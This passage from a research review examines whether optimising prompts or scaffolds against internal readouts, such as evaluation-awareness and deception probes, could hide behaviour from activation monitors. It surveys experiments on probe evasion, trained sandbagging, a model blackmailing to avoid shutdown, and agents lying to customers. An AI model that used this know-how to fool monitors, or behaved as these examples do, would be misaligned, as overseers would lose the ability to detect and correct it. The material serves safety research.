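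Adaptive search is the largest gap. Wachi and colleagues exclude it from their theorems and suggest that it may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but they don't estimate by how much. Sampling from the proposer before the search starts can't measure this effect, because the share of evasive candidates may be quite different once the proposer has received fifty scores.

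## Experiments that chose or optimised prompts by an internal readout

A few experiments have used a readout of a frozen model's activations to choose or optimise a prompt. Most target evaluation awareness, because a safety test is hard to interpret if the model recognises it as a test. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest search of this kind. They had a language model write seven new versions of each of 371 test prompts, then used a probe to pick the version that looked least like a test.

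The prompts come from a role-play set that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released with their deception probes. Each prompt gives the model a character, usually one with a motive to lie, and asks that character a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven new versions of each prompt. A linear probe on layer 23 of Llama 3.3 70B scored each version, with higher scores for text that resembles real use. The original was kept if no new version scored higher. Six models then answered both the original and the selected version, and language-model judges labelled every answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal. On a sample of 500 answers, the judges agreed closely with two human raters.

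The mean score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, and the share of prompts above the probe's threshold of 0.103 rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Almost three-quarters of the prompts still scored as tests after the search. When Xiong and colleagues perturbed sentences at random as a control, 15.1% of prompts were above the threshold. The control shows that not every change raises the score, but not how much selecting by the probe contributed. Sonnet wrote its versions under instructions to imitate real use, so choosing at random from the same seven might have raised the score nearly as much.

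Selection could also account for the whole gain. If the rewrites scored no better on average than the originals, and their scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.013, the best of seven would still score about 0.017 higher than the original. Xiong and colleagues found that the average gain grew with the number of rewrites and levelled off at about seven, so selection produced at least some of the gain, but choosing among seven is weak selection by the best-of-n bound.

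The models' behaviour changed much more than the modest rise in scores would suggest:

| Model | Honest answers, before → after | Deceptive answers, before → after | Refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 → 83 | 350 → 204 | 0 → 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24 → 141 | 205 → 97 | 142 → 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 → 72 | 336 → 204 | 12 → 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 → 73 | 234 → 147 | 82 → 150 |
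| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 → 50 | 342 → 258 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49 → 54 | 291 → 281 | 31 → 36 |

On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The fall in deception was statistically significant in every model except GPT-OSS 20B. The models lied less when the prompts looked less like tests, which is odd because safety researchers usually worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to deception when they perceive a test, but their examples suggest a simpler explanation.

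### The rewrites changed the task

In one example, the original prompt casts the model as an employee who has missed a deadline, has a strict manager and might want to shift the blame. The manager asks why the project is late. Claude, in character, blamed technical problems with software integration, and the judges labelled the answer deceptive. In the rewrite, the user has missed the deadline and asks what to tell the manager. Claude advised taking responsibility, and the judges labelled this honest. The probe's score rose from 0.066 to 0.121, enough to cross the threshold.

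The two prompts describe the same deadline but set different tasks. In the original, Claude plays someone with a reason to lie, so a false excuse is competent acting. In the rewrite, Claude advises a real person and has nothing of its own to lie about. A change from false excuses to honest advice therefore wouldn't mean that Claude had become more honest.

This change was systematic, because the instructions told Sonnet to turn the scenario's question into one that the narrator asks on their own behalf, following the example "what should I say when ...?" Sometimes the facts changed too. One original casts the model as an employee who spreads false rumours about a co-worker called Emily. In the selected rewrite, the narrator asks how to reinforce negative perceptions of her work and never mentions that the rumours are false. The score rose from 0.019 for the original to 0.107 for the rewrite.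 Xiong and colleagues audited all 371 rewrites by hand and judged that the intent had survived, so they presumably did not count the switch from acting to advising as a change of intent.

The labels probably exaggerate the effect. The judges also counted an answer as a refusal if it discussed honesty or deception instead of attempting a reply, and advice about whether to lie can easily fit that description. They counted no refusals from Llama on the originals and 83 on the rewrites, but some of those 83 may be advice.

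Xiong and colleagues also found that the more a prompt's score rose, the more likely the answer was to stop being deceptive, most clearly in Llama, Gemini and Claude. The experiment cannot show whether a fall in evaluation awareness caused this correlation. The correlation would also appear if the rewrites that most completely turned role-play into a request for advice both scored highest and drew the most honest answers.

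The behaviour did change, but it seems this was largely because the models were doing a different job, which is another way for a prompt to improve its score. A scaffold search could have the same problem, since the scaffold determines how a customer's request reaches the model. If the scaffold changed "tell the customer what happened" to "advise me on what to tell the customer", a deception probe's readings might well fall while the messages that customers receive stayed the same.

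Xiong and colleagues used a single probe, which read only Llama, both to choose the rewrites and to measure the result. Their "awareness elasticity" compares how sensitive the six models are to the rewriting. It divides each model's shift in behaviour by the gain in Llama's probe score, so it includes no internal measurement of the other five models. They could easily have added a held-out readout, because their probe was one of six that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues had selected for the same Llama model in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), each from different training data or a different contrast. Scoring the winning rewrites with the other five probes would have shown whether the gain was specific to the probe that chose them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that future work could use better probes and an optimiser such as DSPy to maximise the gain in probe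 score. Such an optimiser would put much more optimisation pressure on the probe than a choice among seven candidates.

### What an evaluation-awareness probe measures

Nguyen and colleagues trained the probe on questions such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, each paired with a "yes" and a "no" as multiple-choice letters. The probe's direction is the average difference between the activations at the two letters. A prompt's score is the mean probe score over all its tokens.

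The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on descriptions of testing and deployment. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores above a randomly chosen case of the other, so chance is 0.5. A classifier based on prompt length reached 0.584, one based on the number of special characters reached 0.598, and random directions reached 0.517. The probe therefore measures more than length and punctuation, but its mistakes still look like responses to format. Prompts that score as tests tend to have more structure, prompts that score as real use are slightly shorter, and some mathematics questions from real users score as tests because they resemble benchmark items.

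Sonnet's instructions listed these same cues: a shorter prompt in a single paragraph, with no lists, labels or headings. The selected rewrites were only about 6% shorter than the originals, but they no longer had the question labels or the formal second-person scene-setting. Part of the gain in score may come from formatting alone.

Removing formatting from a prompt makes a real difference if the model itself uses formatting to recognise tests, but if only the probe responds to formatting, removing it just improves the score. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) tested six models with between one and about fourteen billion parameters, asking each to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain its reasoning. In models below five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons.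 In the largest models they made up about 60%, and about 35% came from remembering benchmarks or inferring the purpose of the prompt. The reasons a model states may not be its real ones, but a second method gave a similar result. In Phi-3 Mini, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal behind a verdict of "evaluation", compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

Singh and Chaudhary then had a language model edit 200 prompts that had scored high for evaluation awareness, replacing test-like wording with wording typical of real use. The edits flipped an average of 48.2% of the small models' verdicts from evaluation to deployment, ranging from 39.0% in Llama 3 8B to 59.5% in Phi-3 Mini. They expect editing to work less well on models above 70 billion parameters, the size of the model Xiong and colleagues probed. The verdicts were also answers to a direct question about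 evaluation, which itself raises the subject.

A probe can also score much higher on familiar prompts than on rewritten ones. The LessWrong post *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports that an evaluation-awareness direction had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions in the framings used for training, but about 0.81 on new framings with matched formats. Random directions, prompt length and format-only features reached about 0.64 in the same comparison. So the direction carries information about evaluation, but its AUROC on prompts rewritten by a search will probably be closer to 0.81 than 0.99, and may be even lower, since the search selects the framings that score best.

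Even a correct measurement of evaluation awareness would not predict behaviour well. According to *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers were about to review its response made it about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same message made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. The kind of test that a model suspects matters too. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with possibly harmful requests 24 to 46 points more often when its written reasoning described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. If a probe merges both suspicions into one score, that score could fall while the more important suspicion remains.

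### Optimising text against a feature

In Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate, the probe only chooses among finished texts. Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) also uses the readout to decide which words to change. It computes gradients through the model, as training does, but uses them to select replacement words instead of updating the weights. This makes it a much stronger way to search with a frozen model than having a language model propose prompts that might score well.

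Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, designed EPO to find out what a part of a model responds to. Left to itself, such a search produces gibberish, so the objective includes a penalty:

L(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t)

Here f(t) is the strength of the chosen feature on prompt t, and H(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which measures how improbable each successive token is under a language model and is low for fluent text. The weight λ sets how much activation the search trades for fluency, much as the earlier λ traded task success against a readout.

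In Thompson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-12B, EPO keeps eight prompts of twelve tokens, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it uses gradients to find promising replacements at each position, then makes 32 variants of every prompt by changing a single token. For each λ, the best of all the variants goes into the next round. After 300 rounds, the prompts range from fluent and weakly activating to strange and strongly activating.

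One experiment searched for text that would make the model predict "dog" next, without using that word. One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a score of 0.97 and a perplexity of 91. Perplexity, another form of cross-entropy, is typically about 40 for ordinary twelve-token passages. The highest-scoring prompt, at 4.62, was a jumble of words and symbols with a perplexity of almost 19,000. Another experiment targeted a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search combined several of these into phrases that hardly anyone would write, such as "ie example, if", which activated the neuron strongly. The results also depended heavily on chance, as maximum activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on this neuron.

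*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such methods combine activation with fluency. Its main task uses 205 features from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active on any given text. It counted only text whose cross-entropy lay within the range of human writing. EPO produced a stronger activation than GPT-4o on 97.3% of features, although GPT-4o had seen a description of each feature and examples of text that activates it. EPO also beat the strongest example in a large training corpus on 95.1% of features. A gradient search can therefore drive a readout, in fairly fluent text, to values that ordinary text almost never reaches and that a language model writing prompts without access to the internals usually cannot reach.

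Graham and colleagues improved on EPO by adding language models. In one version, GPT-4o proposes variations of the candidates every 50 rounds. In another, a second model rewrites the less important words every 15 rounds and keeps the most activating ones. The first version beat plain EPO on 57% of features and the second on 60%. A developer could build a similar combination by giving a prompt-writing model gradient information from a probe.

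A fluency requirement limits the search but doesn't stop it from raising the score in unintended ways. In one of the benchmark's story tasks, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and the method must change an earlier sentence so that "rash" becomes more likely than "sound" as the word for what experts think of the plan. EPO wrote a sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. The score improved, but the story came no closer to describing a hasty plan.

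How much a fluency penalty hinders the search depends on how the results are compared. In ContextBench, a search without the penalty beat EPO on only 6.3% of features, because most of its output was too strange to qualify. *ADAPT* compared raw activations and gave the search without a penalty six independent attempts, and that search beat EPO on 63.2% of features. Stronger penalties also lowered activation across a set of difficult features, and a moderate penalty did not make the prompts noticeably easier for people to interpret. In a search for a system prompt, a fluency penalty would probably weaken the optimisation pressure on the readout, but it could not ensure that a better score meant better behaviour.

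In another ContextBench experiment, optimising against a probe did change behaviour. Graham and colleagues trained a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by answering science questions wrongly when a system log indicated an audit. They then used EPO to search for text that triggers this behaviour. When EPO optimised the probability of wrong answers, none of its prompts resembled the real trigger. When it optimised for the direction of a probe they had trained to detect the trigger, its prompts came much closer and elicited sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. The probe's training data included examples of the cue that controlled the behaviour, which developers worried about unknown deception usually can't supply. But the result shows that selecting prompts by a readout can change behaviour when the readout tracks what drives that behaviour.

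### Pushing evaluation awareness down

In *Minimizing Targeted Activations*, Mody, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reversed EPO's objective, searching for fluent prompts that minimise an internal measure of evaluation awareness in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried five targets, including a direction computed from average differences (much like Xiong and colleagues' probe), a sparse autoencoder feature, and a single neuron.

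Mody and colleagues' search easily lowered the evaluation-awareness score to about seven standard deviations below normal (z ≈ −7). When they ran the same search on a random direction as a placebo, the score fell just as far and the model's behaviour shifted just as much. The low score therefore shows that the search can move the activations a long way along almost any direction, not that the chosen direction has a special connection to evaluation awareness. Random directions can even have a stronger effect than the chosen one, as all 20 control directions did in one setting of *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of features meant to suppress personal information.

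In the experiment closest to writing a system prompt, Mody and colleagues kept a real test passage in the context and let the search write only the text before it, as a developer controls the system prompt but not the user's message. Suppressing the direction did not lower the model's judgement that it was being tested, and raised it slightly. A developer who selected system prompts by this score would have chosen prompts that score much better but leave the model at least as convinced that it is being tested.

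They also scanned the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and found passages with readings about as low as those of the optimised prompts, so a low reading doesn't require bizarre text. A search that controls the whole prompt can easily lower the score by changing the subject to something unrelated to tests, such as a recipe. That isn't deceptive, but the difficulty begins when the prompt has to keep the test.

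The five targets also behaved differently. The neuron's activity correlated with evaluation but did not cause either model's judgement. Mody and colleagues had confirmed that one sparse-autoencoder feature had a causal effect, and the search could switch that feature off completely without broadly affecting other features. This suggests choosing a scoring readout by whether intervening on it changes behaviour, not only by how well it separates examples. Doing so would not make the readout safe to optimise, since a model might reach the same judgement in another way.

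### Why a mismatch with behaviour need not mean concealment

In Mody and colleagues' experiment, the score fell, but the model still judged that it was being tested. This is obfuscation only if the readout originally detected the model's recognition of the test.

Suppose a model recognises a test from the content of a question, while a probe responds mainly to the dry tone of exam writing. The probe performs well on ordinary text because that content and tone occur together. If a search then adds a chatty introduction to the prompt, the change in tone lowers the probe's score, but the model recognises the test exactly as it did before. The search hasn't hidden that recognition from the probe, because the probe never measured it.

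The score is untrustworthy in both cases, but they call for different repairs. If the model's recognition of tests has moved to activations that the probe doesn't cover, retraining the probe on examples from the search may help. If the probe was measuring tone, more examples with the same correlation between tone and tests will produce another tone detector. The placebo helps to tell the cases apart. If a search lowers the score along the chosen direction no further than along a random one, there is little reason to think that it found a weakness specific to evaluation awareness.

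Steering experiments, which add a direction to a model's activations while it runs, give mixed evidence on whether evaluation-awareness directions drive behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model was not using the probe's representation to decide whether to underperform. The model was also following an explicit instruction, so it did not need to work out whether it was being tested.

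*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to suppress evaluation awareness left the measured rate of self-preservation nearly unchanged, but increasing that awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Few of the model's answers mentioned evaluation before steering, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The prompt searches showed a similar pattern, since raising a probe's score produced sandbagging in ContextBench but lowering one did not change Mody and colleagues' test judgements. A state can be enough to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. If that is the case here, lowering a readout to prevent a behaviour is harder than raising one to produce it, because the search has to remove every route to the behaviour and the readout may cover only one.

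Suppressing evaluation awareness sometimes works. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints (optional labels for data types) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model act during evaluations as though it were deployed. But the training had given this model one clear link between recognising a test and acting on it, and behaviour that arises naturally may depend on several such links. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* divides the usual steering direction into a part for recognising the situation and a part for choosing the action. A search could lower a score based on one part without changing the other.

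Selecting on a model's words can also remove signs of test awareness without removing the behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, also studied models trained to use type hints more often in tests. They resampled parts of a model's written reasoning until no detectable mention of being tested remained. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points. Resampling changed the written reasoning but not the weights, so the learned habit survived. Their readout was the model's text, not its activations, but a search that selects for internal scores showing no test awareness could leave a habit intact in much the same way.

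### One prompt for many inputs

None of these experiments establishes that a search for better agent prompts would find true obfuscation, but it could. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that inputs alone can lead a frozen model to produce harmful output while probes score its activations as harmless. They also looked for a universal text prompt that would do this for many different requests, but did not find one.

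The failure to find a universal prompt matters because a system prompt stays the same while customers ask about refunds, broken deliveries and forgotten passwords. Wording that hides a lie in one conversation has little value unless it also works in the others. In the invented customer-service example from earlier, 40% of the starting scaffold's runs are flagged and λ = 0.5. A prompt that hides the deception in a tenth of the flagged runs lowers the flagged share to 36% and adds only 0.02 to the combined score. A prompt that gets the agent to admit failed jobs, and so cuts the share to 10%, adds 0.15. The search will therefore tend to favour honesty if prompts that hide deception work in only a few conversations and prompts that encourage honesty work in many.

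That advantage could shrink during a long search. The score is an average over conversations, so a proposer could combine several narrow tricks in one long prompt, each adding a point or two to the score. A universal prompt may also exist even though none has been found. Such prompts may be hard to find, and later methods could do better.

There is some evidence that a fixed text can control activations consistently across inputs. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for text that reproduces the effect of steering a model to answer in German. A single text worked across many prompts and transferred well to other models. This is easier than obfuscation, because a plain request for German would have a similar effect, and the model doesn't have to keep up some other behaviour while its activations look as if that behaviour were absent.

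A scaffold is also less restricted than a system prompt. It can include a step that rewrites every incoming message before the main model sees it, or one that drafts several rewrites and passes on the version with the best probe score. Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate is a step of this kind, applied to each prompt separately. With such a step, no single wording would have to evade the probe in every conversation, because the scaffold could search for new wording each time. The failure to find a universal text prompt is therefore reassuring about fixed prompts, but much less so about scaffolds that use the readout while they run.

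Bailey and colleagues found that evading the monitors lowered the model's performance when the task was writing correct database queries, and that the loss grew as the monitors covered more layers. The conference version (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss an "obfuscation tax" and adds that some kinds of probe are more robust than others. A search that also scores task success would mark evasive prompts down for this loss. In the invented pool of 1,000 prompts, a large enough loss would cancel the dishonest candidates' advantage in task success. But the loss is probably smallest where the unwanted behaviour is easy, and telling a customer that a failed refund has gone through takes far less skill than writing a correct database query.

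## Experiments on whether an instruction alone changes what a readout sees

A search can return an evasive prompt only if one exists. The simplest candidate is an instruction not to think about whatever the readout detects. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how well 25 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, follow such instructions. Their Activation Controllability Benchmark uses no training or prompt search.

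### The copying task and its six measures

Each prompt asks the model to copy one of 50 neutral sentences, such as "The kitchen smelled of coffee and warm cinnamon." An instruction follows, for example to think about bread while writing or not to think about bread, and a control version omits it. The instructions cover ten harmless concepts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced this design and used it on Claude models. A trial counts only if the copy is nearly exact, so the output is practically the same under every instruction.

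To measure how strongly the activations express bread, Kowalski and colleagues take the activation that follows "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 99 unrelated words. This gives a direction, which they scale to length 1 and call v. For each copied token with activation h, the reading is

h·v = |h| × cos(h, v),

averaged over the sentence. Most of the measures then compare conditions with

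d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean without it) / standard deviation without it.

| Measure | What it tests | Range over 25 models | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Does "think about" raise the concept? | 0.74 to 16.06 | 16.4 |
| Suppress | Does "do not think about" push it below the level with no instruction? | −0.35 to 1.45 | 3.0 |
| Dial Rank | Do requested intensities from 1 to 4 come out in the right order? | 0.35 to 1.00 | 1 |
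| Temporal Control | Does the concept concentrate in the requested part of the sentence? | −0.22 to 6.77 | 6.90 |
| Coverage | How large is Engage on the type of word where it is weakest? | −0.54 to 4.03 | 4.11 |
| Layer Targeting | Does the concept concentrate at the requested layer? | −0.035 to 0.054 | 5.0 |

A measure with value s and full-control value D becomes p = ½ + ½ × s/D, so that no control gives ½ and full control gives 1. The combined score is

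S = 2 × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆)^(1/6) − 1.

Llama 3.1 8B has p-values of 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50, in table order. Their geometric mean is 0.769, which gives S = 0.538, the highest of any model. GPT-OSS 120B has the lowest S, at 0.059.

A high S is weak evidence that a model can hide a concept. A model with full control on four measures but none on Suppress and Layer Targeting would score 0.59, so Llama's 0.538 mostly reflects an ability to raise a concept on request. Gemma 4 31B has by far the best Suppress value, 1.45, but an overall score of only 0.249.

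### Where control works and where it fails

Every model could strengthen its representation of a concept when instructed to, and most could adjust the strength to follow a numerical scale. Kowalski and colleagues point out that a model with this control could in principle keep a signal just below a monitor's threshold. Verbal instructions were less reliable than numerical ones. In Mistral Small 3.1 24B, an instruction to think "intensely" about a concept weakened the concept's representation.

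Models had only rough control over the timing of a concept. They did best when the instruction asked for it at the end of the sentence, and they could not start or stop at an exact word. They also could not confine a concept to adjectives or punctuation, and no model could confine it to a chosen layer. Control was strongest in the late layers, with Engage peaking in the last 15% of layers in 19 of the 25 models. An instruction might therefore have less effect on a readout at an earlier layer, as long as that layer carries the concept at all.

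Many newer models scored lower than their predecessors. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.389, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.351, and the two Gemma 4 models scored 0.249 and 0.175. In the Llama family, the score fell from 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.346 for Llama 3.3 70B and about 0.32 for the two Llama 4 models. Similarly, Lindsey found that the gap between "think" and "don't think" was typically larger in earlier, less capable Claude models. But when Kowalski and colleagues followed two Olmo models through training, the scores rose from 0.09–0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training targeted this ability.

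They suggest that training for reasoning may explain the low scores of recent models, or that control has moved into forms that their measures don't detect. The benchmark can't easily distinguish weak control from a weak readout. The J-lens worked least well on the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B, even when they were told to think about the concept, and these models also have low scores.

### What each readout reported

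Kowalski and colleagues also applied four kinds of readout to the copying task. The readouts received activations only from the copied sentence, never from the instruction.

| Readout | Models | "Think about" | "Do not think about" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes at 1% false positives | 9 | Caught nearly all trials, except in the two newest architectures | Caught 5–21% |
| J-lens, concept among the top ten words | 13 | 76–99% of trials in nine models | Under 10% in 11 models |
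| Activation oracle, confidence that the model is thinking of the concept | A few | Raised | At or near the level with no instruction |
| Natural language autoencoder, concept named in the description | Gemma 3 27B | 32% of trials | None of 500 trials |

The autoencoder's rate of zero is weak evidence that the concept was absent, because the autoencoder also missed two-thirds of the trials in which Gemma was supposed to be thinking about it. The probes are more informative. Their thresholds are set to flag 1% of trials with no instruction, so a rate of 5–21% means that "do not think about bread" leaves more trace of the concept in the activations than never mentioning bread. Psychologists call the similar effect in humans the white bear effect, after an experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one.

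Some of the apparent suppression comes from the activations being shorter. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the activations still pointed towards the concept more than they did with no instruction, but their shorter length brought the reading h·v back down to about its normal level. A readout that used only the angle would have given a higher score on the same trials.

The measured effect of an instruction also depends on its wording and on the scoring rule. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In nearly every trial, the concept still reached the J-lens's top five words at some copied token. Instructions to ignore a concept suppressed it better than instructions not to think about it. These results can't be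 compared directly with the low J-lens rates in the benchmark, because Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept that appeared at any of many layers, while Kowalski and colleagues read one layer per concept.

Telling Sonnet not to think about a concept also made other words appear in the lens. Words beginning with "fail" reached the lens's top five in 93% of those trials, and "damn" did in 82%. Neither appeared when Sonnet was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its failure, although the instruction alone might produce them. In either case, a readout with a broader word list could detect an attempt at suppression even when the concept itself is faint.

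### A hidden concept and an absent one

A model can copy a sentence about a kitchen without using the concept of bread. If the activations contain no sign of bread, the concept may be absent, and a readout that detects none is then correct. Obfuscation requires a behaviour that depends on the concept and continues while the readout's score falls. The copying task has no such behaviour, so even a very low score can't show obfuscation.

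For the same reason, a search would gain nothing from most of these instructions. The concept of bread is in the activations only because the prompt mentions it, and the probes flagged fewer trials when the prompt didn't. A search that compared the two prompts would keep the one without the instruction. To improve a prompt's score, an instruction would have to weaken a concept that is present for another reason, such as the agent lying.

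Gurnee and colleagues test whether an answer depends on a concept by swapping that concept for another in the model's activations. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activation's component for "spider" with an equal amount of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

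The spider question could turn the copying task into a test of hiding. Researchers would tell the model not to think about spiders, then ask for the number of legs. If the reading falls and the model can no longer answer, the concept has gone. If the reading falls and the model still answers 8, it has either hidden the concept or reached the answer by another route, and in both cases the readout fails to detect something that matters. Kowalski and colleagues did not include such a task.

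Information can also be missing from a readout without any instruction to hide it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages with lines of a fixed width. When Sonnet continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared. Swapping those numbers changed the answer, but the same swap did not move the line breaks. Sonnet used the line length in both cases, but it appeared in the lens only when the task was to report it or calculate with it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. A scaffold that turned a decision to mislead customers into a routine step could then lower the reading without making the agent more honest.

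Removing a concept the model relies on should change its behaviour, and in one safety test it did. Sonnet could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. The share of runs in which Sonnet said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. If a search lowers the evaluation-awareness score on a test like this without changing the model's behaviour, there is reason to suspect that the model still recognises the test.

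A model told not to mention something may need the concept in order to avoid it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as describing the Arctic without mentioning white bears. The model avoided the banned words, but probes still recovered the concept, and the model's text was slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than text written without the ban.

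Part of that signal comes from the prompt's own tokens. When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged activations over all tokens, including those in the prompt, the probe's output rose by up to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they read only the last token, the largest rise was 0.28, at layer 3, and it faded in deeper layers. A search could therefore discard a good prompt. For example, if a deception probe averages over the system prompt, the sentence "never deceive the customer" could raise its score while making the agent more honest.

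### When the flagged content stays in the text

Other experiments borrow from neurofeedback, in which people see a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models example sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations along a chosen direction. They reported that the models could then control their activations along that direction.

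Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could succeed by imitating the examples. If the sentences with one label are all kind and those with the other are all cruel, the model can move a morality probe by writing a kind sentence, without any special access to its activations. They therefore had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with only a score from 0 to 100 as feedback. In 45 of 120 tests, the probe's output or the model's own judgement of the sentence differed significantly in the rewarded direction. The effects were small, and more than half came from the sentiment data. In the sentiment results they plot, the readings rose over the session whichever direction earned points, and even when the scores were random.

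*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection. When Gemma 4 31B wrote its own sentences, it moved its readings by 24 points on a 100-point scale in the requested direction. But it moved other models' readings by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them, so its choice of text explains at least part of the result. With the sentence fixed, only three of ten models showed any control. Their readings under "raise" and "lower" differed by 0.4 points in Gemma 4 31B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 in Qwen3.5-27B.

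They then used sentences that a safety monitor flags, such as false statements for a truthfulness monitor. This tests hiding better than the copying task does, because the flagged content is present whatever the model does. On average over six monitors, none of eight models lowered the score as instructed, and one, Qwen3.5-27B, could raise it by about a point. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) likewise found that prompted off-the-shelf models did not evade probes on text that expressed the monitored concept, although their activations shifted slightly towards evasion.

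Together with the benchmark, this suggests that models can stop representing a concept when nothing requires it, but can barely reduce their representation of one that the text contains. The evidence doesn't show whether this holds for an agent that chooses to lie, because the researchers wrote the false sentence for the model. Such an agent may represent the lie differently, and may have more or less control over it.

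Changes in context moved the readings far more than deliberate control did. Over a session, Baldelli and colleagues' monitors drifted by tens of points on the same fixed sentence, whether the feedback was real or random. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a related effect in scripted conversations replayed to a model. In one, the model plays a character who explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The direction for factuality stayed roughly stable on generic questions but changed sharply on questions about the conversation's subject.

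A prompt search controls the context, so it can produce shifts like these even if the model can't control its own activations. If a longer conversation or a role-play happens to lower a deception probe's score, the search will favour it whether or not the agent lies less. The probe would then be reading off-distribution activations, and the drift Baldelli and colleagues reported suggests that this could be a much bigger problem than models altering their activations on request to evade a probe.

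### Holding a concept during difficult work

Copying is easy, and control might disappear on a harder task. Kowalski and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma 3 27B to factor derivatives of polynomials while thinking about one of 30 concepts. The 800 problems had five levels of difficulty, and accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest to 11% on the hardest. To exclude general changes in the activations, they measured how much more the requested concept rose than the other 29 did on average.

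The requested concept stayed above the others, but the gap shrank slightly as the problems became harder, and at the hardest level the uncertainty range for the gap included zero. The gap fell by an estimated 0.026 standard deviations per level, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.043 to a rise of 0.011, so the experiment doesn't settle whether control weakens on harder problems. The instruction did not measurably reduce accuracy at any level.

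This is evidence that a model can hold an irrelevant concept while doing demanding work. It is weak evidence about hiding, because the model was always told to think about the concept and didn't need the concept of bread to factor a polynomial. A lying agent would have to use a concept while keeping it out of the readout. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model could hold two simple concepts at once but had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic silently while holding another concept. Gemma may have avoided that limit if it wrote out its working. A simple lie also needs little silent calculation, so this limit may not stop an agent from hiding one from the readout.

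### What a search could do with such instructions

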